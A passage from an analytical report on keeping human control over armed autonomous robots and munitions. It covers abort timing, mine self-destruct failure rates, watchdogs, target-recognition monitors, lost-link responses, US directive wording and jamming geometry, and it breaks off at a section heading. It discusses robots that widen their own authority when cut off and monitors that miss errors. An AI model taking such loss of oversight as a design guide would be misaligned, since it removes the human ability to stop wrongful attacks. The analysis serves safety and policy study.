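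Allowing only the average total of 11 seconds is also unsafe. If the total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, an operator who sees the first sign of trouble at 550 metres will stop the attack only half the time. To succeed in 95% of cases, the operator needs about 16 seconds, or 800 metres. Waiting 2 seconds for a confirmation and then sending the command again would add 200 metres.

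Turning away late may not help much either. A munition that swerves at three times the acceleration of gravity during its final second moves only about 15 metres to one side, where many warheads could still harm the people at the target. Disarming the warhead does more good at that stage, although the munition would still strike the ambulance at 180 kilometres an hour.

Nayak and colleagues build similar conditions into a score for human control over autonomous cyber weapons. The "override" score is 0 if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. The "time" score is 0 if an action becomes visible and irreversible at the same moment, and rises to 1 if hours pass between the two. The total is a weighted sum of these and three other scores, with illustrative weights of 30% for override and 10% for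 time. Because the scores are added, a weapon still gets the full 30% for an abort button that nobody has time to press, even though such a button is useless. The paper partly addresses this by requiring a check of each score as well as the total.

### Calling off a munition in flight

Makers of loitering munitions advertise the ability to break off an attack. AeroVironment sells the American Switchblade with a "wave-off" function, which lets the operator abandon an approach and choose again, and Israel Aerospace Industries advertises a similar function for the Harop. How close to the target the command still works depends on the speed of the dive, the state of the link and the operator.

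Some loitering weapons had no data link to an operator. Work describes one, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, then search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, particularly during longer searches or over larger areas. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem but had the usual drawbacks of cost and vulnerability.

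Work nevertheless opposes a general rule that people must be able to deactivate a weapon at every step. He gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so keeping a human in the loop would take 40 operators. Time is a bigger obstacle than staffing, since one supervisor could in principle cancel all 40 attacks with a single command. If noticing and deciding take 9 seconds, as in the dive, extra staff would not help, and an operator would have to stop the attack before the munitions leave the bomb.

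He also warns that a blanket rule could lead commanders to use unguided weapons that do more damage to bystanders. This is a serious objection to requiring a stop command up to the moment of impact, but a weaker one to requiring it only until release. The second rule would still have let somebody call off the bomb on its way to the target.

### When stopping is the mistake

A stop command can do harm even when it works. Engineers look for such cases with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to AI systems. The analyst first lists the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who controls what. The method also covers accidents in which every component does exactly what its designers intended.

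In their 2018 handbook for the method, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action. Someone may fail to give a necessary command, give a command that causes harm, give a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply a command too briefly or for too long.

If a warship's close-in gun is in automatic mode while the ship's own helicopter is coming in to land, an officer who believes the gun is in manual mode may not order a hold, and the gun will fire on the helicopter. The officer could also mistake an incoming missile for the helicopter and order a hold, which would disarm the ship during an attack even though the command worked as designed. "If in doubt, stop" is therefore a poor rule for a defensive gun. It suits a robot that hunts for targets much better, because a mistaken stop there usually means only a missed opportunity.

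A crew can make a timing error by giving correct commands in the wrong order, as well as by giving the order after the shells have left. For example, if the crew takes a drone out of autonomous mode before the remote pilot has connected, nobody is in charge of the drone.

How long a hold lasts can matter just as much. Suppose the gun can hit a missile only over the last 1,500 metres of its flight, which a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers in 5 seconds. If the helicopter has landed but the officer has not lifted the hold when those 5 seconds begin, even a short delay may lead to the loss of the ship. If the officer lifts it too early, the helicopter may still be in front of the barrels. A timer could end a hold that the crew has forgotten, but it might also run out while the helicopter is still in the way.

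These are reasons to prefer narrow commands. If the officer mistakenly orders an engage hold, which covers only one target, the gun cannot fire at that missile but can still defend the ship against the next one.

### Keeping the enemy off the channel

An enemy who could send a false hold command to the gun would get the same result as the officer's mistake. A false command to resume, or to attack something else, would be worse. Designers therefore have to protect the channel against forged commands and replayed recordings of genuine ones. An enemy who cannot imitate the operator may still be able to jam the channel, so the robot also needs instructions for what to do if it loses the link.

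Security checks take time, however. If sending and authenticating the command during the dive took 3 seconds instead of 1, the point of no return would move from 550 to 650 metres. Strict checks can also lock out the rightful operator, for example when a unit's codes have expired.

Gun crews make stopping easier than restarting. Under the Navy's gunnery orders, anyone who recognises a dangerous condition can call "silence", and everybody freezes. The on-site supervisor cancels the order with "carry on" when the danger is over. Designers could copy this for robots by requiring more proof for a command to resume than for a command to stop. But the people within earshot of a gun generally belong to its crew, whereas an enemy can transmit on a robot's radio channel. A stop command that anyone can give makes sense as a button on the hull during training, but in combat it would let the enemy stop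 the robot.

### The accident at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training centre. Early reports suggested that a robot had gone out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), relaying another newspaper's account, described a "wildly swinging" computerised gun that fired hundreds of shells while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) mentioned a software glitch as one early theory.

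The official account is different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister, Lekota (2007), says that eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets. The crews had set them to manual, which meant aiming each gun and then clamping its barrels in place. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row.

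Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between the selector lever for the hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins, and the board recommended a redesign. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence. The gun at Lohatla was on manual, so this was not a case of autonomous mode going wrong.

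It is, however, a good example of how little time a person may have to stop a weapon. Accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's written statement put it at under a second, the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) at an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht at eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so 15 to 20 shots would take roughly two seconds, while an eighth of a second allows only one or two. Even two seconds is half the time the operator in the dive example needed to notice the problem.

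A physical limit on the gun's movement might have helped. Richard Young, a defence technology expert whom Engelbrecht interviewed, was sure that there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have kept the gun within its permitted arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald also pointed out that the gun had fixed safety pins to limit its field of fire, and pressed for the report's release. The broken connection explains why the gun swung, but not why nothing blocked it. A working end-stop would have blocked the gun even if nobody had noticed it swinging.

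## How can the robot end autonomous mode by itself?

Some devices can end autonomous mode without a command from the crew. They react to a clock, a position, a count of attacks, a fault or an unfamiliar scene. They matter most for weapons that nobody can reach once they are deployed. Mines are the oldest of these weapons. Much of the field evidence on how often such devices fail comes from mines, because armies have used so many of them.

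### Mines that must become harmless

Hague Convention VIII, a 1907 treaty on sea mines that explode on contact, required mines and torpedoes to disarm after particular events. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose from its mooring, and a torpedo once it had missed its target.

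The treaty set no fixed deadline for anchored mines that stayed in place to become harmless. States promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time", and those without suitable mines promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The treaty also applied only if every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law. The treaty also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it.

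The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines Booby-Traps* (1996) contains the rules for land mines and is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. It defines three mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the mine. Self-neutralisation makes the mine inoperable but leaves it in place with its explosive. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component", such as a battery. Self-deactivation is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on a mechanism acting at the right moment, because it only requires a part to run out.

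Anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance must meet two limits. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. For 10,000 activated mines, this gives:

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines that may remain after 30 days

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines that may still work after 120 days

If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the back-up must disable at least 990 of the 1,000 remaining mines, or 99%. If only 1% of the mines fail to self-destruct, 100 remain, and the back-up is allowed to fail on 10 of them. The protocol sets no limit for the days between the two deadlines, so all 1,000 remaining mines could stay live until shortly before the second. Afterwards, the 990 disabled mines would still contain explosive that somebody has to clear.

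Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the minefield to keep civilians out, which the protocol accepts as a substitute for a timer. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires both a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible".

The protocol also covers mines with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if anybody tampers with it. If such a mine is self-deactivating, the device must not be able to work after the mine itself has stopped working. A robot could pose the same danger if its target selection switched off but its warhead still exploded when somebody moved it.

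In December 2025 the Pentagon issued an interim policy (Department of War, 2025) that is stricter than the protocol in one respect. It requires every activated American mine, however troops deliver it, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates it. The policy also dropped express geographic limits on mine use, so civilians in more places may depend on these mechanisms.

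### Inside a self-destructing mine

*Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the Army's account of how its scatterable mines work. Each mine needs two signals as it leaves the dispenser, usually a physical one, such as spin or acceleration, and an electronic one. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock, which most systems can set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days.

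After a delay that lets it come to rest, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail the test and self-destruct at once. The others stay active until a target sets them off or they self-destruct, which happens between 80% and 100% of the way through the set time. A 15-day mine may therefore self-destruct at any time from day 12. If self-destruction fails, the battery should run down within 90 to 120 days of the mine's release.

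### How often the mechanisms fail

Official figures on how reliably mines self-destruct differ widely. The Pentagon told GAO that mines self-destruct as intended 99.99% of the time, while the Army's own field manual stated that 2 to 5% fail to do so. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance that an American mine is still active after its set period at 6 in a million.

| Official figure | What it counts | Expected in 10,000 mines |
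|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Pentagon, reported by GAO) | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 1 |
| 2–5% (Army manual, 1998) | Mines that fail to self-destruct | 200–500 |
| Over 7% and over 10% (Army study, 2000) | Duds among one type of anti-tank mine, with short and long timers | Over 700 and over 1,000 |
| 6 in a million (Pentagon, 2020) | Mines still active after their set period | 0.06 |

Combat evidence comes mainly from the 1991 Gulf War, in which US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines. At a failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 would have been left. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

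The Department of Defense (2002) disputed the count, pointing out that the contractor had listed 746 duds of an anti-tank mine called RAAM, although US forces had fired only 432. This is a good reason to distrust the RAAM figure, but excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected number. Even as a share of all 118,000 mines, that is a failure rate of about 1%, and any duds in the other sectors or in Iraq would raise it. The rate would be lower if US forces used far more mines than they recorded, which some of the Pentagon's own experts told GAO was possible.

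Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. The Pentagon also told GAO that tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left no live mines. A mine with a dead battery is not live in this sense, but it is still on the ground, and whoever finds it cannot tell whether the battery is dead. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, gives the example of 5,000 bomblets, the small explosives that a cluster munition scatters. If 350 fail to explode and 35 of those are armed, a manufacturer can report either a 7% failure rate or a 0.7% "dangerous dud rate".

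The M85 is a bomblet with a self-destruct fuze, which should set it off if it does not explode on impact. Manufacturers and governments claimed that fewer than 1% failed. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examined places in southern Lebanon that Israel had hit in 2006 and estimated that about 10% had failed, with rates of 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at the three sites with the best data. Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which campaigns against cluster munitions, but Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment. Their method was also conservative because it left out cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly.

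Two of their explanations apply to robots as well. Test ranges usually had hard ground, on which the impact fuze works well, so the self-destruct fuze rarely had to work in tests. In combat, some bomblets were damaged before they had finished arming, so neither fuze could work. A back-up that depends on the same early step as the main mechanism gives much less protection than its own failure rate suggests.

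Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) argues that no newer cluster munition meaningfully changes these conclusions. Recent combat data on American mines are scarce. The last known combat use of Gator, an air-dropped mine system, appears to have been in 1991, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026). In March 2026, Iranian state media showed what weapons experts took to be Gator mines, but CBS News could not verify the images and the US military declined to comment.

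### Limits on a robot that moves

A robot can carry the same mechanisms as a mine, along with others that need a computer. A lost link can also trigger most of them.

| Mechanism | Trigger | State it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The clock reaches a set time | Weapon locked; the robot can still move |
| Geographic boundary | The robot or its target is outside a set area | Weapon locked, or the robot turns back |
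| Cap on attacks | A counter reaches its limit | Weapon locked; remaining ammunition on board |
| Self-destruction | A timer runs out or a test finds a fault | Debris, after an explosion that may hurt people nearby |
| Self-neutralisation | A timer or another signal | Weapon inoperable; explosive still in place |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out | Weapon permanently inoperable; explosive still in place |
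| Fault watchdog | The computer misses a signal or fails a test | A restart, a locked weapon or self-destruction |
| Run-time assurance | A monitor predicts that the robot will break a safety rule | A simpler controller in charge |

Operators already set some limits of this kind, such as the range of speeds that a close-in gun will treat as a threat. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen argues that all machine autonomy is bounded in this way, and that these bounds make human control possible. But such limits do not protect a friendly aircraft that falls within them.

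A time limit is the simplest of these bounds. Its main weakness is that somebody has to set it in advance, when they may not know how long the area will stay free of civilians.

A cap on attacks limits the damage if the robot meets more targets than its commander expected. The patrol robot described earlier makes six attacks an hour on average. If targets appear at random, it has about an 8% chance of making ten or more in an hour. A cap of six would rule that out, but it would also stop the robot before the end of the hour on about 55% of patrols. The commander may consider this a serious drawback if all the targets are legitimate, but the cap could save several lives if the software has started to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles.

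A geographic boundary needs a margin, because a robot takes time to react and its estimated position may be wrong. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second, checks its position once a second and needs 2 seconds to turn. It can cover 90 metres between one check and the end of the turn. If its estimated position may also be wrong by 50 metres, it should start to turn 140 metres inside the boundary. If satellite navigation is jammed, the drone must estimate its position from its own movements. If this adds 10 metres of error per minute, the margin grows to 290 metres after 15 minutes.

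The boundary should apply to the target as well as the robot, because a drone inside the permitted area can still fire a missile into a village just outside it.

### Watchdogs and run-time assurance

A fault watchdog is a separate timer that the main computer has to reset at short intervals, perhaps ten times a second. If the computer freezes and the timer runs out, the watchdog restarts the computer or locks the weapon. The mine's self-test serves a similar purpose, but runs only once, before arming. A watchdog does not detect when a computer that is working normally has chosen the wrong target.

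Run-time assurance can catch some of those errors. The robot has two controllers, one complex and capable, the other simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. A monitor checks the complex controller's next action against a set of safety rules. It hands control to the simple controller if the robot is about to reach a point where the simple controller could no longer keep it within those rules. American F-16 fighters have a similar system for human pilots. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it level, pulls up and then gives control back.

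For a ground robot that must not cross a line, the monitor can use a simple formula. It switches to the simple controller when the distance to the line, d, satisfies

d ≤ v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the robot's speed, t the time between two checks and a the rate at which it can brake. At 10 metres per second, with a check every half second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 5 metres before the next check and another 25 while stopping. The monitor therefore has to act 30 metres from the line.

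After the switch, the simple controller might park the robot, lock its weapon and wait. Designers also have to decide how autonomous mode resumes. An F-16 has a pilot on board to take back control, but if an armed robot resumed autonomous mode automatically, the faulty controller could be running it again within seconds. Requiring a person to restart the mode is safer, as long as someone can reach the robot.

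Run-time assurance works well for rules about position, speed or where a gun points, because a simple program can check them. A rule such as "Do not attack an ambulance" is harder to check, because the monitor would have to recognise an ambulance, which may be what the main software has failed to do.

### Recognising the unexpected

Under some proposals, the robot would switch off its autonomous mode when its software detects an unexpected and potentially dangerous situation. These proposals usually start with an uncertainty threshold. The software gives each possible label a score, and the robot attacks only if the score for a permitted target is high enough, say 95%. Below that, it holds fire or refers the decision to a person.

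This can fail badly with objects that the software has never met. Many image classifiers turn their raw scores into percentages that add up to 100% over the labels they know. Suppose a classifier knows only "armoured vehicle" and "truck", and a combine harvester gets raw scores of 6 and 2. The standard conversion, called softmax, gives

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e²) ≈ 0.98

so the robot treats the harvester as an armoured vehicle with 98% confidence. The figure means only that the harvester resembles an armoured vehicle much more than a truck. A threshold of 99% would have prevented this attack, along with many sound ones.

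Another method, called out-of-distribution detection, is to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. The software compares each new image with the network's training images, usually by measuring distances between the numerical summaries that the network makes of them. If even the nearest training images are too far away, the robot stops. Designers can also train several networks and have the robot stop when the networks disagree. This helps less if all the networks learned from the same images, because they may then make the same mistake.

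Detecting unfamiliar scenes also doesn't reliably detect wrong attacks. A tank under snow may look unfamiliar to the software and still be a legitimate target, while a tank whose crew is trying to surrender may look familiar. An ambulance built on a military truck frame may also resemble the training examples, so a detector that easily flags a camel could miss it.

Designers usually set the distance limit so that the detector halts a chosen share of familiar, sound cases, for example 2%. They cannot choose the share of wrong attacks it will catch and can only measure it on test cases, which may differ from what the robot meets in war. Schraagen makes a similar point about the gap between demonstrations under idealised conditions and real use. He cites the argument that AI depends on large amounts of data and stable collective judgments, which are hard to obtain in wartime.

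### A monitor and 1,000 engagements

Suppose a robot's software would carry out 1,000 engagements, of which 1% are wrong. A monitor checks each one before the robot fires and halts 95% of the wrong ones, but also 2% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong engagements | Sound engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor acts | 10 | 990 |
| Halted | 9.5 | 19.8 |
| Carried out | 0.5 | 970.2 |

The monitor reduces wrong attacks from 1% to about 0.05% of those carried out, but it also halts about two sound attacks for every wrong one. Because most halts are false alarms, an operator who reviews them may start to approve the halted attacks without looking, or ask for a less sensitive monitor. The monitor is worth having if preventing one wrong attack matters more than carrying out two sound ones. Few commanders would hesitate to let two trucks escape to avoid hitting an ambulance, but a ship's crew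 under missile attack might hesitate to risk halting a sound defence.

An average of 0.5 missed errors can still leave a substantial chance of a wrong attack. If the monitor misses each of the ten errors independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The errors may also have a common cause. If all ten involve the same type of ambulance, the monitor might catch all of them or none. An average of 0.5 would then mean a 95% chance of no wrong attacks and a 5% chance of ten.

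The number of errors the monitor misses also depends heavily on conditions. If an unfamiliar battlefield raised the share of wrong engagements to 5% and lowered the monitor's catch rate to 60%, the monitor would miss 20 of 50 errors, forty times as many as before.

Showing that a monitor catches at least 95% of errors takes a lot of testing. If a monitor caught all ten errors in a trial of 1,000 engagements, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, it would have to catch 59 errors in a row, which would take about 5,900 engagements if 1% of them are wrong. Engineers can save time by staging errors, but they can stage only the kinds they have thought of.

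### When the robot cannot see its own mistake

The main objection to such a monitor is that a system may fail to recognise its own error. If the monitor uses the same camera and training data as the software that selects targets, they may both mistake the ambulance for a military truck. The M85 had a similar problem, in that one fault could disable two fuzes, but a failed monitor would not leave a dud behind as evidence.

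A separate sensor and separately collected training data would reduce the overlap. A heat camera, for example, might detect something that an ordinary camera misses. But both systems could still fail on cases their designers didn't anticipate, such as a kind of vehicle missing from both sets of training data.

Defenders of internal mechanisms can point out that timers, boundaries and caps do not depend on the robot's judgement, so a timer still runs out if the software misinterprets the scene. A one-hour limit restricts how many mistakes the robot can make, but it does not prevent any particular mistake within that hour. With six attacks an hour and 1% of them wrong, the patrol robot makes an average of 0.06 wrong attacks per one-hour patrol. If unfamiliar surroundings made half its attacks wrong, the average would rise to three. Without a limit on time or attacks, the number of wrong attacks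 would keep rising until the robot ran out of targets, power or ammunition.

The limits can fail too, as the mines show, and adding a second one helps only if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose a timer and a boundary each fail on 3% of missions. If the failures are independent, both fail on 9 missions in 10,000. But if a fault in a shared computer disables both on 1% of missions, and each also fails separately on about 2%, both fail on about 104 in 10,000. Giving each limit its own clock, power supply and connection to the weapon may therefore help more than making either one more accurate.

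Designers can also choose what happens when the power fails. If the weapon's lock needs electricity to stay open and a spring closes it otherwise, a dead battery leaves the robot unable to fire. Self-deactivating mines rely on the same principle. A drone that runs out of power in the air will still come down with its explosives on board, so its warhead needs a fuze that also becomes safe without power.

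## What should an armed robot do when it loses contact?

Somebody has to choose before launch how a robot will respond if it loses contact with its operator, because nobody can choose during the break. The response may be to carry on as before. A timer or a boundary inside the robot limits how long and how far it can continue, but a drone with forty minutes left on its timer still needs instructions for those forty minutes.

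### Missed heartbeats

An operator who is satisfied with what a robot is doing may send no commands for half an hour, so the robot cannot conclude from silence alone that its link has failed. Designers therefore have the control station send a short periodic signal, called a heartbeat, perhaps once a second. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost.

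A short timeout produces false alarms. Suppose ordinary interference destroys 10% of heartbeats, independently of one another. A robot that reacts after three misses in a row will have 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 3 false alarms an hour. If it waits for five misses, it will have about one every 31 hours. Real interference comes in bursts, so the true rates would be higher. With a long timeout, the robot spends longer behaving as if somebody could still stop it. In five seconds, the munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 250 metres.

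Different responses can have different timeouts. Locking the weapon disrupts the mission little and is easy to reverse, so a drone that hunts for targets might do it after three seconds, circle for two minutes in case the signal returns, and then fly home. A robot with a planned period of radio silence needs the schedule in its memory, or it will abandon the mission when the silence begins.

One-way heartbeats can mislead the robot, because they may keep arriving while the robot's video fails to reach the operator, who is then supervising from a frozen picture. The station can include in each heartbeat the number of the last video frame it received, so that the robot can detect when the operator's picture is out of date. The heartbeats also need a counter and a cryptographic signature. Otherwise an enemy could block the real ones and replay a recording to make the robot act as though it were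 supervised.

### Six responses

| Response | Cost to the mission | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the last orders | None at first, but the orders go out of date | Anyone who fits the target profile, including friendly troops who have moved |
| Finish only attacks already approved | Targets that appear later | People who come near an approved target after the approval |
| Hold fire and wait | Attacks during the gap | Troops who rely on the robot's fire |
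| Return | The rest of the mission | People and aircraft along the route home |
| Self-neutralise | The weapon, and perhaps the robot | People under a falling drone, or whoever finds the explosive |
| Widen its own authority | Little or none | Everyone whom an operator would have spared |

In the patrol example, jamming cuts the robot's link from minute 20 to minute 35. If the robot continues as normal, it makes an expected 1.5 attacks that nobody can stop. If it holds fire until the link returns, it forgoes those 1.5 attacks and then resumes. If it goes home at minute 20 and stays there, it loses the remaining 40 minutes of the mission and forgoes four of its six expected attacks.

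Under French doctrine, when contact is lost unintentionally, the robot continues to follow strictly the last orders it received. How safe this is depends on the orders. A robot can follow "patrol this road and report" for an hour without much harm, but "attack vehicles on this road" may be out of date within minutes if refugees start to use the road.

Finishing only approved attacks is a natural compromise for a drone whose operator marks each target. In autonomous mode, nobody has approved individual targets, so designers have to decide whether "approved" covers only the attack already under way or everything on the robot's list when the link failed. The narrower meaning is safer and has little drawback, since the robot can return to its list after contact resumes.

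Holding fire protects bystanders best, but it can endanger the robot's own side. An infantry platoon that has advanced under a ground robot's covering fire would be exposed if the robot stopped firing. A drone programmed to return home may not find its way, because a jammer that blocks the command link often blocks satellite navigation as well. If the drone does get back, an enemy who follows it learns where its operators are.

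A robot that neutralises itself leaves an explosive for somebody to clear, as mines do, and one that disables itself after every false alarm would soon be useless. Self-neutralisation makes more sense as a last step, after waiting and returning have both failed.

Giving the robot more authority when it loses contact is the hardest response to defend. A drone that needs approval for each attack while connected, but can attack without approval once it loses contact, has more freedom when nobody can correct it. The usual defence is that withholding this authority may be worse for people who depend on the weapon, such as the crew of a ship under missile attack whose gun takes its orders over a failing link. That argument applies to defensive weapons aimed at missiles and is weak for a drone looking for vehicles.

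A robot's response can also change after delivery. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) lists two relevant properties of software-defined systems. Engineers can change the logic that enforces rules of engagement without touching the hardware, and a damaged or cut-off system can change how much risk it tolerates instead of simply failing, which the paper calls "dynamic risk-acceptance adjustment". This might mean that a cargo drone flies through worse weather, but in a weapon it could amount to the sixth response, and a software update could introduce it overnight.

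### What to check when contact returns

When the link returns, the robot and the station have to authenticate each other before supervision can resume, because the end of a jamming attack is a good moment for an enemy to pose as the operator. The link should also stay up for a while before anything depends on it. Otherwise, the robot may lock and unlock its weapon several times a minute as the signal drops and returns.

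Old messages are a less obvious danger. If an operator sends "attack" three times during the break, a radio network that stores messages could deliver all three when it recovers, after the target has gone. The robot should discard any command to use force that is more than a few seconds old, but it can safely obey a late order to stop.

When contact returns, the operator needs the robot's position, mode, remaining ammunition and faults, and a record of what it did while out of contact. The robot needs any orders that changed in the meantime, such as a ceasefire or a new no-fire area. If two control stations have been trying to reach it, their operators must agree on which station is in charge. Approvals given before the break should lapse, so that the operator looks at the scene again before allowing another attack. The robot can keep its weapon locked until a person has done all this and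 expressly restored its authority. In a fast battle, operators will be tempted to restore that authority before reading the record.

### The Fire Scout and the Reaper

The software that carries out a robot's lost-link response can fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed and unarmed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight in southern Maryland. The helicopter should have returned to its airfield, but it flew about 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, coming within about 40 miles of the city. Operators regained control after roughly half an hour by switching to another ground station, and landed it safely. The Navy attributed the failure to a software problem that had kept the aircraft from following its lost-link procedure.

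On 13 September 2009, according to the US Air Force, its operators lost positive control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and the drone was heading out of Afghan airspace. A crewed US F-15E fighter shot it down over a remote part of northern Afghanistan, near the border with Tajikistan. According to later accounts, the missile destroyed the drone's engine, and the operators then regained contact and steered it into a mountainside.

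Neither aircraft attacked anyone or was selecting targets, so the two cases are evidence only about navigation. They show that planners need a backup in case the chosen response to lost contact fails. The Navy had a second ground station within range, and over Afghanistan the Air Force had a fighter close enough to catch a slow, unescorted drone. The Air Force could hardly count on doing the same with a swarm of small drones.

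Two incidents from more than fifteen years ago are weak evidence of how often lost-link procedures fail. Better records may come from Congress. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, three categories that would each include the Fire Scout's flight.

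### The American rule and its missing sentence

The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from November 2012, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon could engage only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. For example, a drone could finish attacking a tank that the operator had marked, but it could not switch to a different tank.

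The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, does not contain this sentence, though people still cite the rule as current American policy. In the corresponding place, the new directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from a special review by senior officials only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

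Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that under this wording any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review. On this reading, a drone designed to pick new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the requirement for urgent military need.

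Removing the sentence may therefore have changed less in practice than it seems. A drone built to choose new targets when cut off would also have counted as autonomous under the 2012 definition, and would have needed senior approval then. But the old sentence was stricter in one respect, because it governed how the weapon behaved, while the new condition depends on what its makers intend. Suppose a semi-autonomous drone loses its link and its tracking software unintentionally switches from the marked truck to the one behind it. Under the 2023 text this is a "failure", a term that expressly includes jamming and degraded communications, and developers must reduce the resulting unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

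Another clause in the 2023 directive partly replaces the old sentence. Tests must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. If the link is down, it cannot obtain input, so it has to stop. But the clause takes effect only when the weapon is about to exceed its limits, so losing contact does not trigger it on its own. A drone that has been given an hour to search a valley may lose contact and keep searching until the hour is up.

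The 2023 text also removed a physical safeguard against lost links. As Scharre points out, the 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they were in the same place as people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 directive extends the exemption to weapons that defend a base over a network from another location, and to those that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. If the network fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down.

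CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and yearly reviews after that. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording may want to check whether a newer text has replaced it.

### Why jamming bites near the target

The war in Ukraine has made lost links routine. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone's receiver uses, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the operator's signal. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the receiver can tolerate noise up to M times as strong as the operator's signal, the jammer cuts the link when the drone comes within

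d(jammer) = d(operator) × √(P(jammer) / (M × P(operator)))

where d is the distance from the drone to each transmitter and P is the transmitter's power. Take an operator 10 kilometres away with a 1-watt transmitter, a 10-watt jammer beside the target, and a radio that tolerates noise 100 times as strong as the signal. The link fails about 3.2 kilometres from the jammer. A drone flying at 25 metres per second then has just over two minutes to go, in which time a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second can travel 1.3 kilometres.

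If a second drone relays the operator's signal from 2 kilometres away, the link lasts until the attacking drone is about 630 metres from the jammer, and the gap shrinks to 25 seconds. Hills, buildings and antennas change all these figures, but contact still tends to break just before the attack, because the operator is usually far from the target and the jammer is close to it.

### Finishing an attack that a person chose

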